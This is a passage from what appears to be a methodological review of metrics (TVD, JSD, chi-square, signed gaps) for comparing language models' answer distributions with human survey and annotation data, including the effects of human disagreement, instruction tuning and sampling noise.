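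Merging options can lower TVD and JSD but never raise them. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares human and model labels for speeches, using both fine-grained and broad categories. GPT-5's TVD from the human labels was 0.57 with the fine categories and 0.33 with the broad ones. The choice between TVD and JSD made little difference in this study. With the broad categories, both measures ranked the four individual models in the same order, from GPT-5 (closest to the human labels) to Qwen-2.5 (furthest). The human and model distributions were far apart, so the measures' behaviour near zero mattered little.

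Metrics can disagree about which model is best, even on ordinary data. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) compared ways of modelling individual annotators on four datasets and found that the best one depended heavily on the metric.

Converting a divergence into a similarity score creates another ceiling. Suppose people are evenly split between two options and the score is 1 minus JSD in bits. A model that chooses A 60% of the time scores 0.993, and one that chooses it 70% of the time scores 0.970. Even a model that always chooses A scores 0.689, the lowest possible score on this item. Scores cluster near 1 because JSD grows roughly with the square of the difference in shares. Subtracting the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of JSD, spreads the three scores out to 0.915, 0.826 and 0.442.

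Crowding also affects similarity scores that do not come from a divergence. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) compares the value rankings of 75 models with those of people. For models near the bottom of its ranking, such as GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Flash, similarity in the shape of their value profiles was mostly above 0.95, while similarity in distance was about 0.3. Qwen-Flash had a higher shape similarity than GPT-5.2 (0.983 against 0.955) but a lower distance similarity (0.291 against 0.317). The low distance scores can also be misleading, because these models' overall scores were still higher than those of 40% to 47% of individual people.

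### A security survey scored in two ways

The choice of score changed the conclusion in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined whether models could stand in for staff of security operations centres, who monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and are hard to recruit. One part of the study took its human data from a published survey of 20 practitioners about how they handle security alarms.

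Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two small Llama models, each simulated a group of the same size answering the questionnaire, ten times per model. The researchers then compared the models' answer shares with the practitioners'. On 1 minus JSD, averaged over questions and runs, every model appeared close to the human data. On a second score, $1/(1+\chi^2)$, most models showed large mismatches, and the ranking of the models changed markedly. Repeated runs of the same model were almost identical, so random variation could not explain the distance from people.

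Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the contrast to options that few practitioners chose. The models reproduced the general shape of the human answers but gave these options too much probability, and chi-square increases steeply with such errors. In a hypothetical case where 5% of practitioners choose an option and a model gives it 20%, 1 minus JSD (in bits) is 0.96, while the chi-square score, with the human shares in the denominator, is 0.68.

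Part of the contrast would appear even without rare options. When people are evenly split and the model chooses A 70% of the time, the JSD score is 0.97 and the chi-square score is 0.86. For small differences, chi-square is about eight times JSD in nats, so a score based on it falls faster whatever the data. The researchers describe the JSD result as relative similarity and the chi-square result as absolute fit, but both scores compare the same two sets of shares. The changed ranking is better evidence that the models make different kinds of error, because a stricter scale alone would mainly lower every model's score. Chi-square also gives the most weight to the least certain human figures. In a sample of 20, a 5% share comes from one person's answer, and if that person had chosen another option, the divergence could be infinite.

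JSD can still show poor alignment. In another part of the study, the six models and the older GPT-3.5-turbo simulated yearly practitioner surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for 2017–2019 and 2021–2025, and alignment was low in every year even on 1 minus JSD. A high score on this scale is therefore somewhat informative, but it cannot rule out large relative errors on minority answers.

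### Adding the direction of the difference

None of these divergences shows which way a model differs from people. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) studied whether models overstate the answers society approves of, which depends on the direction of the difference. The study asked three models ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and compared their answers with those of 5,441 respondents. The models answered as simulated respondents, each with a randomly drawn profile of eight characteristics, such as age, race and party.

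They chose JSD over KL and a chi-square test for three reasons. JSD treats the two samples symmetrically. Measured in bits, it stays between 0 and 1 even when one sample never uses an option, whereas KL can be infinite. It also does not grow with the sample size, unlike the chi-square statistic, which is the chi-square divergence multiplied by the number of respondents. This last objection does not apply to the security study, which uses the chi-square divergence itself.

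Alongside JSD, they introduced a signed desirability gap. They first labelled the most socially approved option or end of the scale for nine of the questions. For unordered options, the gap is the model's share for the approved option minus people's share. If 60% of people and 85% of simulated respondents favour more spending on health insurance, the gap is +0.25. For ordered options, it is the difference between the mean answers divided by the length of the scale:

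$$D=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}}-\bar{x}_{\text{people}}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

The average results with the original survey wording were:

| Model | JSD (bits) | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.141 | 0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.078 | 0.187 | 0.198 |

GPT-4.1-mini was clearly closest to people on JSD, but its answers leaned towards the approved side by an average of almost a fifth of the scale. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest signed gap, partly because opposite errors cancelled. It leaned strongly towards the approved answer on racial diversity and drug addiction, but favoured gay marriage less often than people did, with a gap of −0.169. The absolute gap ignores the sign before averaging, so opposite errors don't cancel.

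The signed gap can also miss a difference within a single item. If every human respondent chooses the middle of a scale and a model's answers are split equally between its two ends, the means are equal, so the gap is zero, but JSD is at its maximum. Chapala and colleagues therefore counted a change in wording as reducing social desirability bias only if both JSD and the absolute gap fell for an item where the model had originally leaned towards the approved answer. When they put the questions in neutral, third-person terms, Llama-3.1-70B's gap on racial diversity shrank but its JSD rose by 0.015, so they did not count this as a reduction in bias.

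The gap depends on how the answers are labelled. On every labelled question, the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one, and Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may reflect a political leaning as well as a tendency to give respectable answers. An evaluator can avoid such labels by measuring the signed difference for one chosen option. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models follow a group's answers, reports the change in one chosen option's share alongside the JSD for each question. It also lists the cases where TVD differs from the size of that change by more than 0.02. In those cases, answers also moved among the other options.

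| Measure | Near unanimity | Without overlap | Uses option order | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | Small, even if the minority shares differ many times over | Always 1 | No | Shares for each option; share of items above a stated limit |
| KL, people first | Large if the model avoids an option that a minority of people choose | Infinite before smoothing | No | Order of the distributions, logarithm base, smoothing constant, largest contributions |
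| JSD | Small, with a low maximum when both sides favour the same option | Always 0.693 nats (1 bit) | No | Logarithm base, whether it includes the square root, signed difference |
| Chi-square, divided by people's shares | Large if the model overuses an option that few people choose | Infinite | No | Number of people behind each rare option, treatment of zeros |
| Wasserstein distance | Small if the few differing answers are near the popular option; equals TVD with two options | Grows with the number of steps between the answers | Yes | Number of options, any rescaling, TVD |
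| Signed gap | Small if both sides favour the same option | Can be zero if opposite shifts cancel | Only in the version for ordered options | Absolute gap, JSD, how the evaluator chose the labels |

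## How far does the score depend on how divided people are?

A divergence score depends so strongly on how divided people are that a respondent with no opinion can score well. Random answers come close to the human distribution when people are evenly split, and always giving the popular answer comes close when people agree. Many older models answered survey questions almost at random once researchers corrected for option order, while recent chat models tend to give the same answer every time. These two kinds of model can get the same average score even though they fail in opposite ways.

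### What random and majority answers score

Suppose an item has two options and a share $p$ of people, at least half, choose the more popular one. If a model chooses that option in a share $q$ of its answers, the total variation distance (TVD) is $|p-q|$. A uniform responder has $q=0.5$ and scores $p-0.5$. A majority responder, an artificial respondent that always gives the more popular option, has $q=1$ and scores $1-p$. The worst possible model always gives the less popular option and scores $p$.

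Researchers describe how divided people are either by the share of the most chosen option or by normalised entropy, which for $K$ options is

$$H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are evenly split.

| People choosing the majority option | Normalised entropy | TVD of uniform responder | TVD of majority responder | Worst possible TVD |
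|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two artificial respondents tie on items where 75% of people agree. An evaluator can therefore reverse their ranking by choosing different items. If half the items have an even split and half have a 95% majority, the uniform responder has the lower mean TVD, 0.225 against 0.275. If three-quarters of the items have a 95% majority and the rest have an even split, the majority responder has the lower mean, 0.16 against 0.34.

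The majority responder has to identify the more popular option, but it has no information about how much more popular that option is. On an item where 95% of people choose the same option, the score barely penalises this missing information.

The position of the tie depends on the measure and the number of options. With Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), it moves to a majority of about 83%, where normalised entropy is 0.66. With KL divergence, taking people's distribution as the first argument, the majority responder's score is infinite if anyone picks the other option, so it loses to the uniform responder unless everyone agrees. On a four-option item scored by TVD, the tie can fall anywhere between a normalised entropy of 0.50 and 0.77, depending on how the remaining answers are spread.

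### Random answers that looked like representation

The uniform responder's advantage on divided items explains some early findings about whose opinions models reflect. In their census study, revised in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for label bias in models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by averaging each model's answers over different orders of the options. They used every possible order, except for long lists, where they used up to 5,000, and OpenAI's models, where they used up to 50.

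After this correction, the base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. The entropy of the human answers varied far more between questions. For example, Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models gave a near-even split on both questions.

A model can produce this kind of even split without being uncertain on any single prompt. If it always answers "A", and each of two options is labelled A in half of the prompts, its averaged answer is exactly 50% for each option. The even split therefore means that the content of the options made little difference to the answer.

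Comparing such a model with several groups therefore ranks the groups by how evenly they are divided. Suppose younger people split 55 to 45 on a question and older people split 80 to 20. A uniform responder has a TVD of 0.05 from the younger group and 0.30 from the older one, so it appears to represent younger people better, although its answers don't depend on the question. Its TVD from the younger group would be the same if that group split 45 to 55. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models with the populations of the 50 US states, and in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA.

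Their result suggests that the group differences Santurkar and colleagues reported from OpinionQA may reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread, rather than the training text. The base models in that study were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and models in general poorly reflected people over 65 and widowed people. Within income, ideology and religion, the well-matched groups were the ones whose answers were closest to uniform. People over 65 and widowed people had the answers furthest from uniform within age and marital status.

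This explains the ranking of groups without reference to whose writing the models learned from, though it does not prove that the training text had no effect. Before the correction for option order, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the trend on the US opinion surveys. A better test of representation would compare groups that are equally divided but lean in opposite directions. If one group splits 70 to 30 and another 30 to 70, a uniform responder has a TVD of 0.20 from both, and any difference in a model's scores must come from the direction of its answers.

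In the census study, the entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers already varied more from question to question, although it generally remained above that of the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Later models do considerably better when researchers ask them for percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of 45 models in the SimBench benchmark, had a mean TVD of 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform responder. Near-random answering does not explain these later models' results well, and their results depend on human disagreement in a different way.

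### Instruction tuning and human consensus

Hu and colleagues, who built SimBench, compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and calculated how much tuning changed the average score in each group. A uniform distribution over the answer options scores 0, and a perfect match with the human answers scores 100. The gain fell almost linearly as people became more divided, with a correlation of −0.942. It reached 40 points on questions with strong consensus, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss on the most divided questions.

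The correlation is so high partly because each point averages many questions. Hu and colleagues also fitted a regression to about 208,000 individual results, and it explained 17% of the variation in TVD. It predicts that as human entropy rises from 0 to 1, a base model's TVD falls by 0.25 and a tuned model's rises by 0.10. On two-option items, a uniform responder's TVD would fall by 0.50 over that range and a majority responder's would rise by 0.50. Base models thus partly resemble the uniform responder, and tuned models partly resemble the majority responder.

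Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training objectives. Base models learn to predict text, and this objective heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. Many chat models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. For two answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the ideal outcome of this training is

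$$\ln\frac{q_A}{q_B}=\ln\frac{q^0_A}{q^0_B}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

where $q^0$ is the starting model's distribution, $q$ is the trained model's, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, the starting model also chooses A 60% of the time, and the reward model has learned a difference of 0.405, which corresponds to 60% in a logistic choice model. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model chooses A in 98.9% of its answers. Its TVD from people rises from 0 to 0.39, although the reward model represented their preferences correctly. If 95% of people prefer A, the same training takes the model to nearly 100% and raises its TVD to only 0.05.

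The calculation shows how training can narrow a distribution, but tuning also improved the average score in SimBench. Hu and colleagues split its effect into two parts with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's predicted distribution. Tuning lowered that entropy by 0.11 on average, which reduced the score by 1.74 points. Its direct effect raised the score by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct gain comes mainly from models getting better at following instructions and taking on the described perspective.

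Another of their comparisons indicates that further training does not always narrow a model's answers. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54 overall, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The ordinary version did best where people agreed, while Centaur improved as human answers became more diverse.

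### Separating tuning from the way models answer

The main weakness of the SimBench comparison is that it uses token probabilities for base models but stated percentages for tuned ones. When Hu and colleagues also used token probabilities for tuned models, those models scored much worse, in many cases far below a uniform responder. A good deal of the direct gain of 6.46 points may therefore come from asking for percentages, and the mediation analysis cannot separate this effect from that of tuning.

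*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a Pew survey. The questions were asked about the general population and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. In one approach, the models answered in free text as individual interviewees, and another model assigned each reply to an option. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of people choosing each option. The uniform responder had a mean TVD of 0.271.

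| Model pair | Interview answers, base | Interview answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When both the base and tuned models gave interview answers, tuning increased TVD by 0.12 to 0.20, even though the researchers raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. When both stated percentages, tuning changed TVD by less than 0.04. The closest equivalent to the SimBench comparison is between the base models' interview answers and the tuned models' stated percentages. There, tuning lowered TVD by 0.050 for Qwen and 0.089 for the larger Olmo, but less than half of either improvement remained when both versions stated percentages.

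Other work that holds the method constant also finds that tuning narrows the models' own choices. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce answers in given proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from every stage of training, the mean TVD from the requested proportions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. RLHF cannot be the only cause, because Mistral 7B worsened from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning that its developers describe as training on examples without RLHF. A version of Qwen2.5 further trained on code, without instruction tuning, was no worse than its base model.

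Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 OpinionQA questions to answer as simulated Americans. In 57% of the person-question pairs that they repeated 50 times, it gave the same answer every time. The pooled answers had a TVD of 0.46 from the survey, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once for the population's percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 benchmark, reports a similar contrast. JSD from the US General Social Survey was 0.056 to 0.090 when models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave a distribution.

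Narrowing also appears outside opinion surveys. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version worded all ten answers similarly for 1% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for 28.5%. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, used models to simulate groups of people who linked words to colours or judged how similar two concepts were. Versions trained on preferences were generally no more varied than their untuned counterparts, with some exceptions among Google's Gemma models, and the models generally showed less variety than people. Both studies measured diversity rather than how closely a model matches the share of people who give each answer, and a more diverse model may still favour the wrong answers.

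There is strong evidence that tuning makes a model's choices more uniform. How much it helps on consensus questions is less certain, because part of the gain in SimBench probably came from the change of method. The averages in these other comparisons also don't show where the crossover would fall if base and tuned models gave their answers by the same method.

The crossover at about 0.8 may come partly from the score, because it is very close to the entropy of 0.81 at which the uniform and majority responders tie. If tuning moves a model from somewhat random answers towards somewhat one-sided ones, TVD alone would produce a benefit below roughly this entropy and a loss above it. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it holds only for two-option items, whereas many SimBench questions have more options. The effect Hu and colleagues observed is also much smaller than a complete switch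 from uniform to majority answers would produce. With a 95% majority, that switch would lower TVD by 0.40, or about 120 points on their scale. The models clearly had more information about the questions than either artificial responder, but the position of the crossover is still weak evidence about where tuning starts to harm what a model has learned about people.

### Giving advice on everyday dilemmas

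STAR, a dataset of requests for advice, tests what models recommend rather than how they answer a survey. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led from Google Research, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned these into 2,262 short scenarios, each with two possible courses of action. For each scenario, ten annotators from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the action they considered preferable. The researchers then asked each of 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario at a temperature of 1.0 and used another model to identify the recommended action in each reply.

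The gap was the difference between the percentage of annotators and the percentage of model replies that favoured the same action. With two actions, this equals the total variation distance (TVD) in percentage points. When annotators were evenly split, the gap for many models was close to 50 points, the largest possible for an even split. It shrank as the annotators approached agreement.

A respondent that always gives the same answer has a gap of exactly 50 points on an evenly split scenario, whichever action it recommends. The gap there therefore measures only consistency, not the quality or direction of the advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured consistency directly, as the share of a model's replies that recommended the action it chose more often. Even where people were most divided, this share was mostly above 90%, with an average above 91%. An average of 91% corresponds to a gap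 of 41 points.

It is debatable whether a single model should vary as much as a population. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of whom people and models would give a scarce organ to, notes that some critics consider such comparisons unfair because human samples contain many individuals. A person asked the same question 20 times would probably repeat the same advice too. But Taubenfeld and colleagues also took one reply from each of ten models from different series, which is closer to asking ten people. Agreement among these models never fell below 83%, so users who switch to another assistant will often receive the same recommendation.

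When people mostly agree, the direction of the advice matters more than its consistency. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted how often a model's more frequent recommendation matched the majority when at least 80% of annotators agreed. Frontier models went against the consensus in 15 to 20% of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse and were often barely better than chance when the consensus was below 90%. In one scenario, a user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the annotators advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking immediately. In another, 90% thought a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a worried team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

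A mean gap can make these errors look small. Suppose that in every scenario 90% of people make the same choice, and that a model gives the same answer every time it sees a given scenario. Its mean TVD is 0.10 if it never opposes the majority and 0.22 if it opposes the majority on 15% of scenarios. In the second case, those 15% account for more than half of the total TVD.

The instructions contributed to the narrow range of answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues required each model to reply in no more than two sentences and recommend exactly one action, because most models otherwise described both as reasonable. Annotators could answer that the actions were about equally good. They did so in 7% of cases, which the researchers counted as half a vote for each action. Excluding these votes did not change the main conclusions. The results describe what a model recommends when someone insists on a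 clear answer, and unrestricted replies might convey far more uncertainty. The human shares are imprecise because each is based on only ten people's answers. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since had successors.

### Do models recognise disagreement?

A model that gives the same answer repeatedly may still be able to tell which questions divide people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) allowed models to answer "unknown" or "hard to say" to some questions. Every model chose this option more often when three human annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. STAR's instructions prevented models from expressing this kind of doubt.

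Models can also disagree with one another where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that human coders had already labelled. Among the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement with a coder whose label the researchers had set aside fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people. Classifying texts differs from giving advice, but this result shows that the uniformity in STAR does not extend to every subjective judgement.

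A model may also be uncertain about different questions from the ones that divide people. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared views about ownership in 42 scenarios. Models shared a single view in 28 of them and people did in 18, but models sometimes split into separate camps where people agreed. A measure of total diversity would miss such cases. Russo and colleagues found that models failed to reproduce the diversity of people's moral judgements on divisive dilemmas, although prompting models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the difference.

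Researchers can make answers more varied by giving a model information about each simulated respondent. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured answers to a six-item questionnaire with five options per item. Mean entropy was 1.24 bits when the prompt described no respondent, 2.01 bits when it included information from one other questionnaire, and 2.20 bits for people. Checking only the variance would have missed this difference. The variance was similar in all three cases because the model with no described respondent chose the two ends and the middle of the scale and skipped the options between them.

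Conversely, a model's variance can be closer to people's without a better overall match. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of people's answers to 22 questions was 0.10. A model without extra training produced 0.06, and two versions fine-tuned on survey data produced 0.09. Yet a statistical test found a difference between the full human and simulated distributions on 20 of the 22 questions for the original model, and on 21 and 22 for the fine-tuned versions. These counts can't be used to rank the models by closeness, but they show that a model can produce a realistic spread of answers and still get the shares for individual options wrong.

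### Should a model reproduce human disagreement?

Whether any of this counts as misalignment depends on what a model is supposed to do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents a range of views that people can reasonably defend. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts whatever perspective someone specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A divergence from the shares of people who chose each answer directly measures only distributional pluralism.

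A model that stands in for survey respondents should clearly match the proportions of people who hold each view. If 60% of voters support a policy, a simulation in which all of them do is wrong. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adopts this aim and tries to fit models to detailed data on human values, but accepts that other aims may be equally valuable in other settings.

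Some researchers extend the concern to models that advise people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models often gave a single recommendation where people persistently disagree. It argues that a model should not only match the majority but also represent the range of morally plausible judgements and express uncertainty where people do. Taubenfeld and colleagues add that a model that always takes the same side in a dilemma could push millions of users in the same direction, whereas one adviser who did so would have little influence on society.

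*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that pluralism is not primarily a property of a model's combined outputs. Each user sees only their own conversation. Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether someone should report a friend's misconduct. A model that randomly tells 60% of users to report and 40% to stay silent has a TVD of zero, but no user learns that the question is disputed. On this view, the model should show users other reasonable positions during the conversation, especially when a user has expressed only one position.

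Matching the share of people who give each answer can also conflict with other things developers want. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models often predicted answers about conspiracy theories and manipulative attitudes less well than a baseline that picks every answer equally often. That is a defect in a simulator of human opinion, but an assistant would hardly be better if it endorsed conspiracy theories as often as the public does.

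Taubenfeld and colleagues describe their comparison as a diagnostic tool. They do not claim that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the human distribution, and they leave open how it should ideally behave when people really disagree. Diagnosis is the most defensible use of the result. A large gap on a divided item shows that a model consistently takes one side. That is useful to know, but it is not an error in the way that recommending the Iceland trip against unanimous human advice may be.

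Matching the human split by giving verdicts at random is a poor goal for an adviser. A model that explains both sides of the misconduct dilemma, mentions that people disagree and then recommends reporting gives the user far more than a random verdict would. If it recommends reporting every time, its TVD is 0.40, the same as for a model that orders everyone to report without explanation. TVD compares only how often each option is chosen, so it doesn't measure the difference between the two models' replies.

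## How much data does it take to call a small divergence a match?

It takes roughly 325 answers each from the model and from people to show that the share choosing a given option on a two-option item differs by less than five percentage points when 95% of people agree, and about 1,700 each when people are evenly split. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of success if the model's true share equals people's. Many evaluations have ten or twenty answers per item. In samples that small, two groups from the same population can look different, and a model that differs considerably from people can have a measured divergence of zero.

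### The noise floor

If researchers draw two samples from the same population, the true divergence is zero, but the sample shares still differ by chance. These differences don't cancel out when averaged, because a divergence is never negative. Even a perfect match therefore has an average measured divergence above zero, called the noise floor.

The floor for JSD follows from the earlier approximation for close distributions, which is one eighth of the sum of $(\hat p_i-\hat q_i)^2/p_i$ over the options. Here $p_i$ is the true share of option $i$, and $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are its shares in samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers.

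A sample share has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so the squared difference averages $p_i(1-p_i)(1/n_1+1/n_2)$. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves $1-p_i$ in front of the bracket, and adding up $1-p_i$ over $k$ options gives $k-1$. The floor is therefore

$$E[\mathrm{JSD}]\approx\frac{k-1}{8}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

With five options and 100 answers a side, this floor is 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits), or a base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.12. Measuring a distance of 0.12 in such a study would give no reason to think that the model and people differ. If the evaluator reads the model's answer shares from its token probabilities, those shares have no sampling noise, so the $1/n_2$ term disappears and the divergence floor halves.

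Single results scatter widely around this average. With $n$ answers on each side, $4n$ times the JSD approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. In the five-option example, about one in twenty perfect matches will have a JSD above 0.024 nats. Averaging over many items reduces the scatter but does not lower the floor, so a perfect match on 1,000 such items would still have a mean JSD of about 0.01 nats.

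A real difference can easily be as small as the divergence that chance alone produces. With two options and 50 answers a side, chance produces an average JSD of 0.005 nats, which is also the true JSD between a population that splits 50 to 50 and one that splits 60 to 40.

The formula assumes that every option appears several times in each sample. With 100 answers in each sample, an option that 2% of people choose should appear about twice per sample, and it adds about a fifth more to the floor than the formula predicts. An option that 0.1% choose usually appears in neither sample, so it usually adds nothing. On average it adds about 0.0006 nats, a quarter of what the formula predicts. For a question with hundreds of rarely chosen options, such as the choice among 300 airports, the formula would set the floor far too high.

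*Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023), where the options are words, handles this by counting only the words that researchers can expect to observe. Rare options also make individual values less stable, according to *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output* (2022), which derives the mean and variance of the JSD. An evaluator who doubts the formula can simulate the floor by repeatedly drawing two samples of the right sizes from the pooled answers and computing their divergence.

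### Ten annotators per item

The floor for total variation distance (TVD) depends on how much people agree. Suppose ten annotators judge each two-option item, as in the STAR dataset, and a perfect predictor knows the exact share of the population that prefers each option. The expected TVD between its prediction and the ten annotators' split is 0.12 if the population is evenly divided and 0.06 if 95% agree. The floor for JSD hardly changes, at 0.014 nats for the even split and 0.015 for the 95% majority, because JSD divides each option's squared difference by that option's share.

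A single TVD threshold is therefore much easier to meet on consensus items. If an evaluator counts any TVD below 0.08 as a match, the perfect predictor will match the annotators on 91% of items with a 95% majority but on only 25% of evenly split items. This noise must explain some of the tendency for models to match people better where people agree, but it is too small to explain the gaps of nearly 50 points that many models had on STAR's most divided scenarios.

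Using a small sample of annotators to choose items can also overstate how much people agree on them. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of items with true majorities of 80%, 90% and 99%, and an evaluator keeps only those on which all ten annotators agreed. The chance of unanimity is 11%, 35% and 90% respectively. The remaining items have an average true majority of 95%, but their observed majority is 100%.

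A model that matched the population exactly would have a mean TVD of about 0.05 on these items, while a model that always gave the majority answer would have a TVD of zero. The evaluator would then rank the second model above the perfect match. The evaluator can avoid this error by using one group of annotators to choose the items and another to measure the shares.

### Estimating the floor from survey data

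A large study of simulated survey respondents shows how much the floor can affect the conclusions. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked whether a model told that a person is Black and Republican uses both facts. Their human data came from 15 waves of a Pew survey panel, fielded between 2017 and 2021. They gave eight models profiles with one, two or three features, such as age, race, income, party or religion, and asked them to distribute 1,000 hypothetical respondents over the answer options. They compared each result with the answers of the real respondents who fitted the profile, if there were at least 20. The main analysis covers 15.7 million simulated distributions.

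Adding features shrinks the human groups, which raises the noise floor. The researchers estimated the floor in two ways. First, they split each group of at least 40 people into random halves and measured the TVD between them. Both halves come from the same population, so any difference is noise. Second, they derived a formula for the TVD that a perfect simulator would be expected to have from a group of $n$ people:

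$$E[\mathrm{TVD}]\approx\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The error in each share is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$, so its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that. For a question with four equally popular options, the floor is about 0.15 with 20 respondents and 0.07 with 100.

The split-half value should be twice the formula's. Each half has only half the respondents, which increases the noise by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and comparing two noisy samples with each other, instead of one sample with the truth, adds another factor of $\sqrt2$. After allowing for this, the observed split-half noise was within 2% of the prediction, even though the formula ignores survey weights. In simulations with groups as small as 20, the formula overstated the floor by at most 4%.

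| Features in the profile | GPT-4o-mini against people | Two halves of the human group | Two runs of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.212 | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| Two | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Three | 0.269 | 0.147 | 0.120 |

All values are mean TVDs, and the last column comes from four runs of a single survey wave. GPT-4o-mini's error was well above the floor in every row, so sampling noise cannot explain its mismatch with people. However, when profiles went from one feature to three, its error rose by 0.057 while the split-half noise rose by 0.068, so the apparent loss of accuracy on more detailed profiles could be entirely due to smaller human groups.

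The model's answers were also quite noisy. When the researchers reran GPT-4o-mini with the same prompts, its answers to a typical item moved by 0.12, more than the difference between two halves of a one-feature human group. A single run is therefore poor evidence about any one item. But the average error over the whole wave varied by less than 0.001 between runs, so conclusions about averages were much more reliable.

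Without a correction for noise, the study would have produced a false finding. The models seemed to do worst on unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, as earlier research would predict. But unusual combinations also have few respondents. The raw TVD for Republican atheists was 0.277, and the researchers attributed 0.099 of that to sampling noise. After they subtracted the expected noise from every group, unusual combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones.

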